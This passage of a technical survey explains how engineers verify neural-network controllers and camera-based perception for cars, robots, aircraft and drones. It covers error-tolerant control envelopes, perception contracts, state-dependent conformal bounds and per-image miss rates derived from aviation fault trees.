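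Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) report a similar result with a highway simulator in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. Their envelope keeps a car from hitting the car in front, whatever that car does within its physical limits. The first network violated the envelope in 14,917 regions. Simulations from these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's normal traffic and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop, which was rare in training. They then trained a smaller network on many more emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier still found 11,059 regions where it violated the envelope, and simulations from these produced thousands of crashes.

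A network that fails verification can still be usable if the monitor runs alongside it and replaces forbidden actions. When the front car braked hard and the network's own car braked at its weakest, the first highway network crashed in 99.6 percent of runs without the monitor and in none with it. The monitor needs a fallback action that is always safe, and the action it substitutes may be far from the one the network selected.

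The main limitation of the 2024 method is scale. The largest networks Teuber and colleagues had verified contained 270 neurons, far fewer than a network needs to interpret camera images. The verifier must check the whole invariant set, whereas verifiers that handle much larger networks often check only small regions around individual inputs.

### A proved envelope with an error threshold of zero

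All these proofs assume that the car or robot carries out exactly the action the network computes. When the robot is at the wall (p = 0), its only permitted velocity is zero, and since it cannot reverse, any forward error drives it into the wall. Its error threshold is therefore zero, even though the proof of its envelope is correct.

Aiming to stop further from the wall only delays the collision. Suppose the robot aims to stop 10 centimetres away, but its velocity is too high by 1 centimetre per second. It creeps forwards at that speed, cannot undo the movement, and reaches the wall after ten seconds.

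The remedy is to let the robot reverse, so the new envelope permits any velocity v between −V and V with Tv ≤ p. If the error is at most δ, the robot can command −δ at the wall, and its actual velocity then lies between −2δ and 0. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert prove that this envelope tolerates errors of up to V/2. Their criterion requires the actual velocity to be permitted too, so −2δ cannot be below −V. This is somewhat stricter than safety requires, since with a single wall the robot could survive errors of up to V by always commanding full reverse. If there is a second wall behind the robot at distance W from the first, the error must also be at most W/(2T), because otherwise the robot could be sure of avoiding one wall only by risking hitting the other.

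The cruise control envelope has the same defect as the forward-only robot. At a gap of 12 metres and a closing speed of 12 m/s, it permits only braking at exactly 6 m/s². If the car brakes at 5.99 m/s², it leaves the invariant set, and no later action is certain to prevent a collision. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert found this problem in the 2024 paper's envelope, so they revised it and proved the new version safe and robust.

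Such a revision has to keep some braking power in reserve. For example, if errors can reach 0.5 m/s², the network can command 5.5 m/s² and the car will brake at between 5 and 6 m/s². An envelope calculated for braking at only 5 m/s² requires a gap of 14.4 metres at 12 m/s, instead of 12 metres, and even at that gap it permits any braking between 5 and 6 m/s². The highway envelope of Prebet and colleagues is already calculated in a similar way, from the weakest braking that the car is certain to achieve.

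### A game between actions and errors

An envelope and a network can each fail to tolerate errors, and designers need to know which is at fault. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert distinguish the two cases by describing the control loop as a game between two players. Demon chooses the actions and tries to keep the system safe. Angel chooses the sensor errors, the action errors and the plant's behaviour, and tries to cause an accident. The names follow the conventions of the logic. An envelope is robust if Demon can always win using only permitted actions.

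Let E(x) be the set of permitted actions in state x. In each cycle, Angel chooses a sensor reading x̂ close to the true state x, Demon chooses an action a, and Angel adds an error e. The test for a robust envelope is then

$$\forall x \;\; \forall \hat{x} \;\; \exists a \;\; \forall e: \quad a \in E(\hat{x}) \;\text{ and }\; a + e \in E(x)$$

where x ranges over the invariant set. For every state and every reading, there must be some permitted action that remains permitted whatever error follows. The order matters. If "there is an action" came after "for every error", Demon could see the error first and cancel it, which no real controller can do.

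A network does not get to pick the best available action, because training has already fixed its choice. The test for the network is therefore

$$\forall x \;\; \forall \hat{x} \;\; \forall e: \quad N(\hat{x}) + e \in E(x)$$

The first test concerns only the plant and the envelope. If the envelope is not robust, retraining the network cannot make it pass the second test, so it makes sense to check the envelope first. Failing the first test is not always conclusive, because the failure may occur at a state in the invariant set that the loop never reaches.

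The first test is useful even without errors, because it then checks whether the envelope permits at least one action in every state. An envelope that permits nothing in some state would pass the ordinary safety proof, which shows only that no permitted action is unsafe.

The reversing robot illustrates the difference between the two tests. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert take T = 1 and V = 10, so the envelope tolerates errors of up to 5. In place of a network they use a simple formula for the velocity:

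$$v = M - \frac{100}{p + 10}$$

With M = 10, the robot's next distance from the wall is p²/(p + 10). This is never negative, so the robot is safe if there are no errors. But at the wall the formula gives v = 0, and any forward error causes a collision, so this controller lacks the envelope's tolerance for errors of up to 5.

With M = 9.5, a robot at the wall backs away at a speed of 0.5. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert proved that the robot stays safe for distances between 0 and 100 even when the velocity and the sensor are both wrong by up to 0.25 at the same time. The worst case is a robot at the wall whose sensor reads 0.25. The formula then gives a velocity of 9.5 − 100/10.25 = −0.256, and a velocity error of 0.25 changes this to −0.006, so the robot still moves away from the wall. The sensor error and the velocity error each reduce the original speed by about half of 0.5.

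A single threshold has to be low enough for the state that tolerates the least error. With an exact sensor, this controller tolerates a velocity error of 0.5 at the wall but 5.5 at a distance of 10. In *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026) calculate a separate margin for each region of the state space and each action. They divide the states into a finite grid, compute a safe controller for the grid, and then find how far the next state could shift without leaving the cells that the safety proof relies on. They prove that their margins are larger than those of an earlier method, which required the entire grid model to stay valid under the disturbance.

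### Rounding error as part of the budget

The errors in this game can come from worn brakes or an imprecise motor, but Teuber, Lohar and Beckert were mainly interested in rounding. Verifiers such as N3V treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but small control computers often use fixed-point arithmetic. This stores each number with a set number of binary digits after the point and cuts off the rest. With eight digits after the point, each operation can be wrong by up to 1/256, and a network performs thousands of operations in a row. In this part of the work, the exact network serves as the reference controller, and the rounded version is its imperfect copy.

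Once an error threshold is proved, engineers can choose the fastest arithmetic that stays within it. With 32 bits for every number, the robot's velocity formula has a rounding error of at most 0.00000537 and takes 68 clock cycles. The proved threshold is 0.25, over 40,000 times as large. A program called Daisy searched for shorter number formats that provably stay within 0.25 and found a version that uses at most 17 bits per number and takes 30 cycles.

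The savings were much smaller for real networks. The cruise control network has 256 neurons and over 12,000 parameters, and its proved threshold is an acceleration error of 1.0. Daisy still needed 31 or 32 bits for each number to guarantee that rounding error stayed within this threshold, which saved 3.66 percent of the bits and no time. This may be partly because a guaranteed bound must cover the worst case at each of thousands of operations, so the true rounding error could be far smaller. As in the crosswind example, all sources of error share one budget, so a rounding bound of the full 1.0 leaves no allowance for error in the brakes.

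Including errors made verification slower but not impractical:

| Network | Check with exact outputs (min) | Check with errors (min) | Bits if all numbers use the same format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 | 9.3 | 32 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 1.0 | 1.0 | 32 |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 18.9 | 27.5 | 42 |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 15.8 | 19.1 | 42 |

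Generating the code took one and a half to two hours per network, and engineers only have to do it once for each.

### When the network picks from a list

The last three networks in the table score every available action instead of outputting a number that the machine carries out directly. The machine takes the action with the highest score. The cruise control version chooses between full braking, no acceleration and full acceleration.

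For a controller that picks the action with the highest score, a limit on the error of the action makes little sense. Suppose "brake" scores 2.313 and "no acceleration" scores 2.312. A rounding error of 0.001 in each score can reverse the order, and the car then coasts instead of braking at 6 m/s². More precise arithmetic cannot remove this problem, because two scores are equal at the states where the network switches between actions, and any error there can decide the outcome. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert ask where errors change the network's behaviour, since errors will certainly change it somewhere.

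The threshold therefore applies to the scores. If every score can be wrong by up to δ, the difference between two scores can be wrong by up to 2δ. The network can then select only actions whose exact scores are within 2δ of the highest, so it is safe if the envelope permits all of those actions.

In the cruise control example, at a closing speed of 12 m/s, the envelope permits full braking at any gap but coasting only above 13.2 metres. The network must therefore switch from coasting to braking before the gap falls to that distance, and by then "brake" must lead by more than 2δ. Above 13.2 metres, rounding can safely flip the choice between the two, because both are safe. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert proved a threshold of δ = 0.01 for their three-action network, so the lead must exceed 0.02 wherever the runner-up would be unsafe.

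The proof also depends on what each action in the list physically does. Prebet and colleagues found that the highway simulator's default "brake" action only lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15 and the car speeds up. An envelope that assumes braking slows the car therefore can't show that a network using this action is safe, however far the network's chosen action outscores the others. Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to direct braking and acceleration and trained new networks.

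Teuber, Lohar and Beckert applied the same method to the two aircraft networks that the 2024 paper had proved safe with exact arithmetic. Both remained safe with small errors, so the original aircraft envelope tolerates at least some error. Mixing number formats saved 5 to 6 percent of the bits but made neither network faster.

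## Error limits for learned perception

The aircraft and cruise control networks in the previous section receive distances and speeds, so a formula can define which outputs are safe for which inputs. No such formula exists for a network that reads camera images. LaneNet, which finds lane markings, takes a colour image of 512 by 256 pixels, or 393,216 numbers, and nobody can write down which combinations of these numbers make up a lane. But the requirement that the car stay in its lane is still simple, so designers set the error threshold on the network's estimate of the car's state, such as its distance from the lane centre and its heading.

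A limit on the image itself is possible in principle. Wang, Huang and colleagues divide the problem into two steps in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (2021). The first step finds the largest error in the estimated state that the controller tolerates, which existing control tools can do. The second finds the largest change in the image that keeps the estimate within that error, which is much harder because it requires working backwards through the network. They suggest guessing a limit on the change, computing the resulting range of estimates, and adjusting the guess.

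They computed such ranges for a small network that decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Its output should be 0 or 1, and for a given disturbance of the image, the output was guaranteed to change by no more than about 0.1 on average and 0.29 at most. They had to demonstrate the control half on a separate example, partly because the method was not yet efficient enough to treat both together. The analysis also assumes that the network is exactly right about an undisturbed image. Even without these problems, a limit on how far each pixel may change would describe dusk or fog poorly.

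### Which estimates are safe

Let x be the true state and z the network's estimate. The controller g computes its action from z, but the plant starts from x, so the next state is f(x, g(z)). Designers begin with a set I that is invariant when the controller receives the true state. For each state in I, they then collect the estimates after which the next state is still in I:

$$Z(x) = \{\, z : f(x, g(z)) \in I \,\}$$

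A car in a lane shows how this works in one dimension. Its offset y from the lane centre must stay between −1 and 1 metre. At each step, the controller moves the car sideways by half the estimated offset ŷ, towards where it takes the centre to be. Wind can push the car by up to 0.1 metres either way:

$$y^+ = y - 0.5\,\hat{y} + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.1$$

The car stays in the lane whatever the wind does if y − 0.5ŷ lies between −0.9 and 0.9. Solving for the estimate gives

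$$2y - 1.8 \;\le\; \hat{y} \;\le\; 2y + 1.8$$

| True offset (m) | Allowed estimates (m) | Allowed error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.8 to 1.8 | −1.8 to +1.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 to 2.8 | −1.3 to +2.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 3.8 | −0.8 to +2.8 |

In the middle of the lane, the estimate can safely be wrong by up to 1.8 metres in either direction. At an offset of 1 metre, it can be at most 0.8 metres too low, because with a lower estimate the controller would steer back too little to counteract the wind. A single threshold of 0.8 metres for all states would reject a safe network that errs by a metre only near the centre.

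As with errors in the action, the threshold depends on the controller. If the controller corrected a fifth of the estimated offset, the threshold would fall to 0.5 metres. If it corrected one and a half times the offset, the threshold would be 0.27 metres, because the controller would amplify the error. Wind and perception error share one budget, as wind and sensor error did in the crosswind example.

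### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a function M that gives, for each true state, a set of estimates that the network may return. Let P(x, e) be the network's estimate in state x and environment e, where the environment covers things like lighting, weather and road surface. The contract has to meet two conditions over the set I and a stated range of environments E:

$$\text{conformance:}\quad P(x,e) \in M(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in I,\; e \in E$$

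$$\text{preservation:}\quad f(x, g(z)) \in I \quad \text{for all } x \in I,\; z \in M(x)$$

If both conditions hold and the car starts in I, it never leaves I, by the same induction as for a control envelope. The preservation condition doesn't involve images, so ordinary verification tools can prove it. All the studies below estimate conformance, which does involve images, from samples.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) worked out such contracts for a simulated electric car that uses LaneNet to stay in its lane. They divided the states into cells by offset and heading. In each cell, they fitted a linear formula for the network's typical estimate, since a network often has a consistent bias. They then used an optimisation program to find the distance from this typical estimate to the nearest estimate that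 would break the invariant, and took that distance as the radius of the allowed set.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the network tends to underestimate the true offset y by 20 percent when y is between 0.8 and 1 metre. Its typical estimate is 0.8y, and the lowest safe estimate is 2y − 1.8. The gap between them is 0.84 metres when y is 0.8 and 0.6 metres when y is 1, so the radius for the whole cell is 0.6 metres. Splitting the cell at 0.9 metres would raise the radius to 0.72 metres in the inner half. Smaller cells therefore allow more estimates, and Hsieh and colleagues saw the same effect.

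The researchers collected at least 300 images per cell on two-, four- and six-lane roads, by day and at dawn. CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, confirmed that the code for the controller and the plant model met the preservation condition. To measure conformance, the researchers calculated the share of test images that produced an estimate in the allowed set. With the finest of three grids, which had 160 cells, this share exceeded 90 percent in several cells. It was higher when they tested only on the two-lane road.

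However, the share was low in a band of cells running through the centre of the lane, because the chosen invariant requires that the tracking error never increase. In the one-dimensional example without wind, this requirement allows only estimates between 0 and 4y for a positive offset y. At 5 centimetres from the centre, an estimate that is 10 centimetres too low violates the invariant, although the car is in no danger. Exactly at the centre, the only allowed estimate is zero.

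Hsieh and colleagues argue that failures near the centre matter little, and that a better invariant should fix those in the rest of the band. Until someone finds one, the proof is incomplete, because a car that steers towards the centre has to pass through these cells. They also warn against reading the share of conforming images as the probability that the car is safe, because they sampled states and lighting evenly and a car on the road would meet some conditions more often than others.

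A second case, a farm robot that steers between rows of corn, showed the same pattern. Here the team also counted headings more than 30 degrees from the row as unsafe, because the network becomes highly inaccurate at those angles and the robot might not recover.

### Finding the conditions under which a contract works

Hsieh and colleagues fixed the range of environments in advance, whereas *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses an algorithm to search for it. Its main case is a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A network marks key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns these into the aircraft's position and orientation. The approach starts 2,300 metres from the touchdown point, and the aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes. Because a landing ends, the team used reachable sets instead of an invariant set. The preservation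 condition then requires the aircraft to stay inside the boxes for every sequence of estimates that the contract allows.

The algorithm samples states and lighting conditions and fits a contract that covers a chosen share of the resulting estimates. It then computes the reachable sets. If they stay inside the boxes, the search ends. If they lie partly outside, the algorithm splits the starting states into smaller groups, discards lighting conditions in which the estimates are far off, and fits a new contract. If a reachable set ever lies entirely outside its box, the algorithm reports a counterexample.

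After 12 rounds, the algorithm had found a range of lighting conditions for which the reachable sets stay inside the boxes. At normal brightness, it excluded some sun angles because glare hides the key points on the runway. In dimmer light, it kept those angles because the sun makes up for the missing brightness. A designer who set only a minimum and a maximum brightness would have missed this.

The contract covered 92.4 percent of about 40,000 sampled estimates. The target was 90 percent coverage with 99.9 percent confidence, for which Hoeffding's inequality requires about 34,500 samples. But the inequality assumes the contract was chosen without looking at the samples, and the algorithm fits the contract to them, so the true share could be slightly lower.

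A bigger gap lies between 92.4 percent and the 100 percent that the proof assumes. In 30 simulated landings under the accepted lighting, 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, or about 14 per landing. The proof covers only landings in which every estimate conforms, so it did not cover a typical one. All 30 landings still met the requirement, and only one left the computed reachable sets. This is probably because the sets allow for errors that push the aircraft the same way at every step, while real errors partly cancel. Thirty successes in 30 runs show, with 95 percent confidence, that the success rate is at least 90 percent, but that bound is far below the rate required in aviation.

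Eight of ten simulated landings in the excluded lighting broke the requirement. For another set of starting positions, the algorithm reported a counterexample, and all 30 simulations from it failed.

The second case was a drone that flies through a series of gates in varying light and fog. Its position estimates were so sensitive that Li and colleagues lowered the target to 70 percent, and the final contract covered 72.4 percent of the samples. On 20 simulated flights in the accepted conditions, 93.6 percent of the estimates conformed and every flight was safe. Outside those conditions, 19 of 20 flights failed.

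### From the estimate back to the true state

A perception contract starts from the true state, which is not available on board. An inverse perception contract starts from the estimate and returns a set that should contain the true value. For example, if the lane-keeping network errs by at most 0.3 metres, an estimate of 0.6 metres means the true offset is between 0.3 and 0.9 metres. The controller can use this range while the machine is running.

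Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tried this on a real quadcopter landing on a pad. The quadcopter estimates the pad's position from a printed marker, and most of the error arises because the camera image lags behind the measurement of the quadcopter's own position. From 5,000 recorded measurements, they trained a second network to return an ellipsoid around the pad's likely position. The training penalised ellipsoids that missed the true position. It also penalised large ones, since an ellipsoid as big as the room would always contain it.

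The quadcopter may switch off its motors only inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high at the pad. If the ellipsoid fits into a box of this size, the quadcopter lands. If not, it flies to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measures again. It landed safely in all ten trials with this rule, and in one of ten when it acted on every estimate immediately. The rule protects against landing in the wrong place, but nothing guarantees that later measurements will be more accurate, so the quadcopter might never land.

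Conformance was again a measured rate, with the ellipsoid missing the true position in 0.19 percent of test measurements. Sun and colleagues mention about 300 measurements per test, although a single miss in 300 would be 0.33 percent. One miss in 530 would give the published figure, but even that is compatible with a true rate of almost 1 percent. The paper also proves an upper bound on the miss rate, but the bound is only useful when there are many more samples than network weights. This network has over 8,000 weights, so the measured rate is the better evidence.

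*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses an inverse contract to correct a car's perception as it drives. A network trained on about 5,000 examples generates a range of possible true states from each estimate. A rule then selects the riskiest of these, and the controller treats it as the true state. For example, if the car ahead could be between 15 and 25 metres away, the controller uses 15 metres.

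The proof that the car stays in its invariant set requires two assumptions. The true state must always be among the generated ones, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The second assumption suits following distance, because braking as if the car ahead were 15 metres away is also safe if it is 25 metres away. It fits lane position less well. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the estimate is 0 and the true offset could be anywhere from −0.8 to 0.8. Both ends are equally risky. If the rule selects 0.8 and the true offset is −0.8, the controller moves the car another 0.4 metres the wrong way and out of the lane, whereas the car would have stayed in the lane without the correction.

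The tests covered 54 scenarios in a driving simulator, combining three roads, six weather conditions and three steering controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real networks. The correction made 33 of the other 45 (73 percent) safe, and the corrected runs took 2.8 percent longer on average. Miao and colleagues found that in the 12 remaining scenarios, the generated states did not always include the true state. On test data, they included it 91.2 percent of the time.

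The 12 failures were spread unevenly across the three steering controllers. After correction, one controller was safe in all 15 bad-weather scenarios, another in 12 and the third in only 6. All three drive safely with perfect perception, so the difference suggests that they need different limits on perception error, like the controllers in the one-dimensional example. Rain and fog also caused the detector to miss a vehicle entirely, which needs a limit on its probability instead of a limit in metres.

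### Conformal bounds that vary with the state

The contracts above derive the allowed errors from the requirement. Designers can also start from measured errors and work out which states the system could reach. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns such measurements into a bound without assuming anything about the shape of the error distribution.

Suppose engineers record 1,500 runs of the control loop, note the largest perception error in each, and sort these 1,500 numbers. If a new run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 1,501 possible places in the ranking. With a probability of at least 95 percent, it is therefore no larger than the 1,426th number. In general, for N runs and an accepted failure probability α, the bound is the number at position

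$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Using the largest error per run makes the guarantee cover whole runs. Successive images in a run resemble each other, so treating them as independent samples would invalidate the method.

A single error bound for all states can be very loose. If a camera is accurate on most of a track but poor on one stretch, the bound must cover the errors on that stretch and is larger than necessary elsewhere. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into regions and computes a bound for each. It splits a total failure probability of 5 percent among the regions. With seven regions, each gets about 0.7 percent, so the bound for a region is the tenth-largest error out of 1,500 instead of the 75th-largest. Adding regions therefore moves each bound closer to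 the largest error in its region, but most bounds no longer have to cover errors that occur elsewhere.

They tested this on a standard simulated problem in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from an image, and the track is 1.8 units long. They put the bounds into Verisig, a program that computes reachable sets, and followed the car for 90 steps:

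| Perception bound | Widest reachable set | Average computing time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| One for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 |
| One for each time step | 0.225 | 1,044 |
| Three regions | 0.203 | 2,084 |
| Five regions | 0.163 | 2,729 |
| Seven regions | 0.115 | 5,249 |

With one bound for all states, the car's possible positions at some point in the analysis covered half the track. Using seven regions, each with its own bound, reduced this to about 6 percent. An algorithm selected the regions using 500 runs, and the team computed the bounds from 1,500 others, so the method doesn't reuse samples, which is a weakness of the landing contract. It takes more computing time because a reachable set that straddles two regions has to be followed separately for each.

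In a longer study, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), Geng, Waite and colleagues let the regions have different failure probabilities. They can then give a region with large errors more of the 5 percent, which lowers its bound. They also tried the method on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner using laser distance measurements. The gain was smaller there. The largest clearance from the walls they could verify was 21.1 centimetres with bounds by region, compared with 20.0 with bounds by time step. Each analysis took around 200 hours.

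In separate test runs, the racing car's errors stayed within the regional bounds in about 97 percent of runs, above the guaranteed 95 percent. For the car in the valley, the share was between 94.7 and 96.1 percent, which is consistent with 95 percent given 2,000 test runs. Like the reactor test, these tests counted whole runs, so their results are stronger than the shares of individual images that conformed. Up to 5 percent of runs still have no guarantee, and the analysis covers only 90 steps for one car and 50 for the other.

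### When lighting or scenery changes

Sampled conformance holds for conditions like those in the samples, and a small change to the quadcopter's setup was enough to leave those conditions. Sun and colleagues recorded their data with the camera software set to store one image at a time. When they raised this to five images, the camera lag grew and the miss rate rose from 0.19 to 11.05 percent, although the room, the marker and the network were the same. Li and colleagues list such shifts as a limitation of their method.

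One response is to make the conditions part of the guarantee, as the landing study does. An airline could then allow camera landings only when the brightness and the sun's angle are within the accepted range. The conditions have to be measured at the time of landing, and the list has to include everything that affects the perception error. The landing study's guarantee covers only brightness and sun angle, so it may not hold when there is snow on the runway.

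Engineers can also recalibrate the error bounds. Waite and colleagues trained their network on images with varying contrast, then deployed it on blurred images, where it made large errors in some places. They computed the bounds from blurred images too, so the guarantee held without retraining the network. This method handles a change between training and calibration, but it would not help if the blur appeared only after calibration. The team leaves the move from simulation to real vehicles for future work.

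A third approach adds a margin for changes that nobody has seen yet. If a shift in conditions can alter the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points, a bound calibrated to hold for 98 percent of runs will still hold for at least 95 percent after the shift. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) uses a form of this approach, robust conformal prediction, for a vehicle that plans its path among pedestrians. A generative model produces data for new environments, and the margin allows for differences between the generated data and reality.

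Designers cause some shifts themselves when they change the controller. A different controller takes the car to different states, where the perception errors may be larger, so Waite and colleagues require all calibration runs to use the final controller. If engineers use the measured bound to improve the controller, the problem becomes circular, because the bound also depends on the controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses this by limiting how much the controller changes at each step. It uses the runs' sensitivity to these changes to calculate an allowance for the shift, which it includes in the next bound. The paper applies this method to errors in a learned plant model, but the same circularity affects perception.

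The controller can also help keep perception reliable. In *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, a 2026 paper on robots that follow one another by camera, the safety requirement includes keeping the leader within the camera's range and field of view, because the follower otherwise has no usable estimate. The farm robot's limit of 30 degrees serves the same purpose.

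The size of the margin is hard to determine for a change of weather. When engineers change the controller, they can use the plant model to calculate how far the runs will shift. They have no such model for how much a new kind of fog will change a network's errors, so they have to assume a limit. If that limit reaches 5 percentage points, no finite bound can guarantee 95 percent of runs.

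## From accident rates to error rates per decision

A detector either reports a vehicle in fog or misses it. A miss has no size in metres, so designers can only limit how often it happens. Safety engineers have long set such limits for valves, relays and sensors by dividing a tolerable probability of harm for the whole machine among its parts. For a learned component, the limit has to be expressed as an error rate per decision, for example per camera image.

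### Dividing a tolerable probability

An aviation safety assessment lists what could go wrong and rates each failure by its worst credible effect. The worse the effect, the lower the allowed failure rate. A catastrophic failure may occur at most once per billion flight hours. The limit for a minor failure, which slightly reduces safety margins or slightly adds to the crew's work, is once per thousand flight hours.

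Engineers divide an objective among components with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a harmful event to its possible causes. If any one of several causes is enough to produce the event, their probabilities roughly add up. An objective of 10⁻³ could be split into 4 × 10⁻⁴ for one component and 6 × 10⁻⁴ for all the others. If several causes have to occur together, their probabilities multiply, but only when the causes are independent. For example, if two sensors each fail independently with probability 0.01, both fail with probability 0.0001. If they fail because the same ice blocks both, the probability that both fail stays near 0.01.

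Conventionally, only hardware gets a failure probability. For software, aviation guidelines prescribe how rigorously developers must work, depending on how severe a failure would be, and deliberately omit failure probabilities. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that a learned component needs both rigorous development and a failure probability, because it can be wrong on some inputs even if its developers followed every rule.

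A trained network gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so its failures are not random in themselves. The randomness lies in which images it encounters:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x \mathbf{1}(x)\,P(x)$$

Here P(x) is the probability of encountering image x, and **1**(x) is 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Machine-learning researchers call the failure probability the generalisation error, meaning the expected error rate on new data. It depends on the surroundings as well as the network, so the same network can have a different failure probability at another airport.

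### A braking alert that may miss 2 signs in 10,000

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for the sign, and a simple rule determines whether to raise the alert. The pilots are still expected to see the sign themselves, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, with an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

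The alert can be missing because the warning system malfunctions, hardware breaks or the network doesn't recognise the sign. An earlier safety assessment of the same system treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. Pai corrects this, since the alert can also be missing while all the equipment is working.

The fault tree allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to sign detection. An average flight encounters two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The units are imprecise, because the objective at the top of the tree is per flight hour and the average flight lasts four hours. If the allocation were per flight hour instead, the limit would be 8 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, so the published figure is the stricter of the two.

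The number of images the network gets depends on the aircraft. At the maximum taxiing speed of 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's reaction time of three seconds. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20 metres. If the system must be able to detect the sign from 85 metres away, that leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for which the design uses 12 images.

The system raises the alert if the network finds the sign in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if at least 7 images fail. Suppose each image fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that 7 particular images fail and the other 5 succeed is p⁷(1 − p)⁵, and there are 792 ways to choose the 7. Adding the cases with 8 to 12 failures gives the binomial formula:

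$$P(\text{no alert}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

| Miss rate per image | Probability of no alert |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 |
| 0.124 | 0.0002 |
| 0.15 | 0.0007 |
| 0.2 | 0.004 |

The target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a miss rate of about 0.124 per image. Pai specifies 0.1 to leave a margin, and at that rate the formula gives a quarter of the target.

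A network that misses one sign in ten thus seems good enough for a system that is allowed to miss one in 5,000. Even for a target of 10⁻⁷, the formula gives an acceptable network miss rate of about 0.04. Nearly all of this safety comes from the voting rule, and its calculated benefit is this large only because the formula assumes that the images are independent.

The threshold also depends on how many detections are required. Requiring 5 would raise the permitted miss rate to about 0.17, and requiring 7 would lower it to about 0.08. However, requiring fewer detections causes more false alarms. If the network wrongly detected a sign in 10 percent of images without one, requiring 5 detections instead of 6 would make a false alarm eight times as likely, again assuming independence. Pai leaves false detections to future work and concedes that the requirements are too optimistic because they omit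 them.

The earlier assessment, which used a different probability distribution, required 5 detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19. With those values, the binomial formula gives 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice Pai's target.

Pai also derives a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187, which is the average share of missed images in a window plus one standard deviation. This allows at most two misses in a window of 12 images. Even if the images were independent, a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would exceed this limit in 11 percent of windows, so the ratio cannot be used as a limit that every window must meet.

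### 26,393 test images

Nobody can measure the true miss rate, because that would require every image the camera might ever take. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, as in the reactor study, to calculate how many test images are enough. The gap between the specified 0.1 and the permitted 0.124 is 0.024. Pai takes half of it, 0.012, as the margin and accepts a 0.1 percent chance of a misleading test. The required number n is then

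$$n \ge \frac{\ln 2000}{2 \times 0.012^2} = \frac{7.601}{0.000288} \approx 26{,}393$$

If the network misses no more than 10 percent of these images, its true miss rate is at most 11.2 percent with 99.9 percent confidence. At that upper bound, the binomial formula gives about 1 missed sign in 10,000, which is half the target. Pai notes that the inequality is pessimistic and that a normal approximation would need fewer images. The approximation needs roughly 7,000 images for the same margin and confidence.

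The calculation requires independent images, so it can't use every frame of a video. Images from one approach to a sign show the same sign in the same light. Recording 2,200 approaches at twelve images each would produce over 26,000 images, but if the results within each approach are all right or all wrong, those images provide only as much information as 2,200 independent ones. The safe choice is to draw one image from each of 26,393 approaches.

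At that scale, testing the whole alert becomes a realistic alternative. About 34,500 approaches without a missed alert would show, with 99.9 percent confidence, that the system meets its target. This test requires no assumptions about how the images within an approach are related, but it is hard to pass. A system that misses 5 signs in 100,000 is four times better than required, yet it would complete 34,500 approaches without a miss only 18 percent of the time. Allowing for a few misses would require more approaches.

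### When the images fail together

Low sun, dirt on the lens or a faded sign affects all 12 images of an approach. In the extreme case, the network either finds the sign in every image or misses it in every image. Voting then does not lower the miss rate, so a network with a miss rate of 0.1 per image misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. To meet the target, the miss rate per image would have to be as low as the target itself, 2 × 10⁻⁴.

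Much rarer joint failures are enough to exceed the target. Suppose glare hides the sign completely in 1 percent of approaches, and in the rest the network misses each image independently with a probability of 9.1 percent. The average miss rate per image is still 10 percent, so a test on single images would not distinguish this network from one whose failures are all independent. But the network with glare failures misses at least 1 percent of signs, 50 times the target. To meet the target, these failures must affect fewer than 1 approach in 5,000.

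Correlation can also be weak, with some approaches merely harder than others. A standard statistical model, the beta-binomial distribution, gives each approach its own miss rate. With an average of 0.1, it produces these results for the 12-image rule:

| Correlation between images of one approach | Typical variation in the miss rate | Probability of no alert | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
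| 0 | none | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | ±0.03 | 0.00018 | 0.9 |
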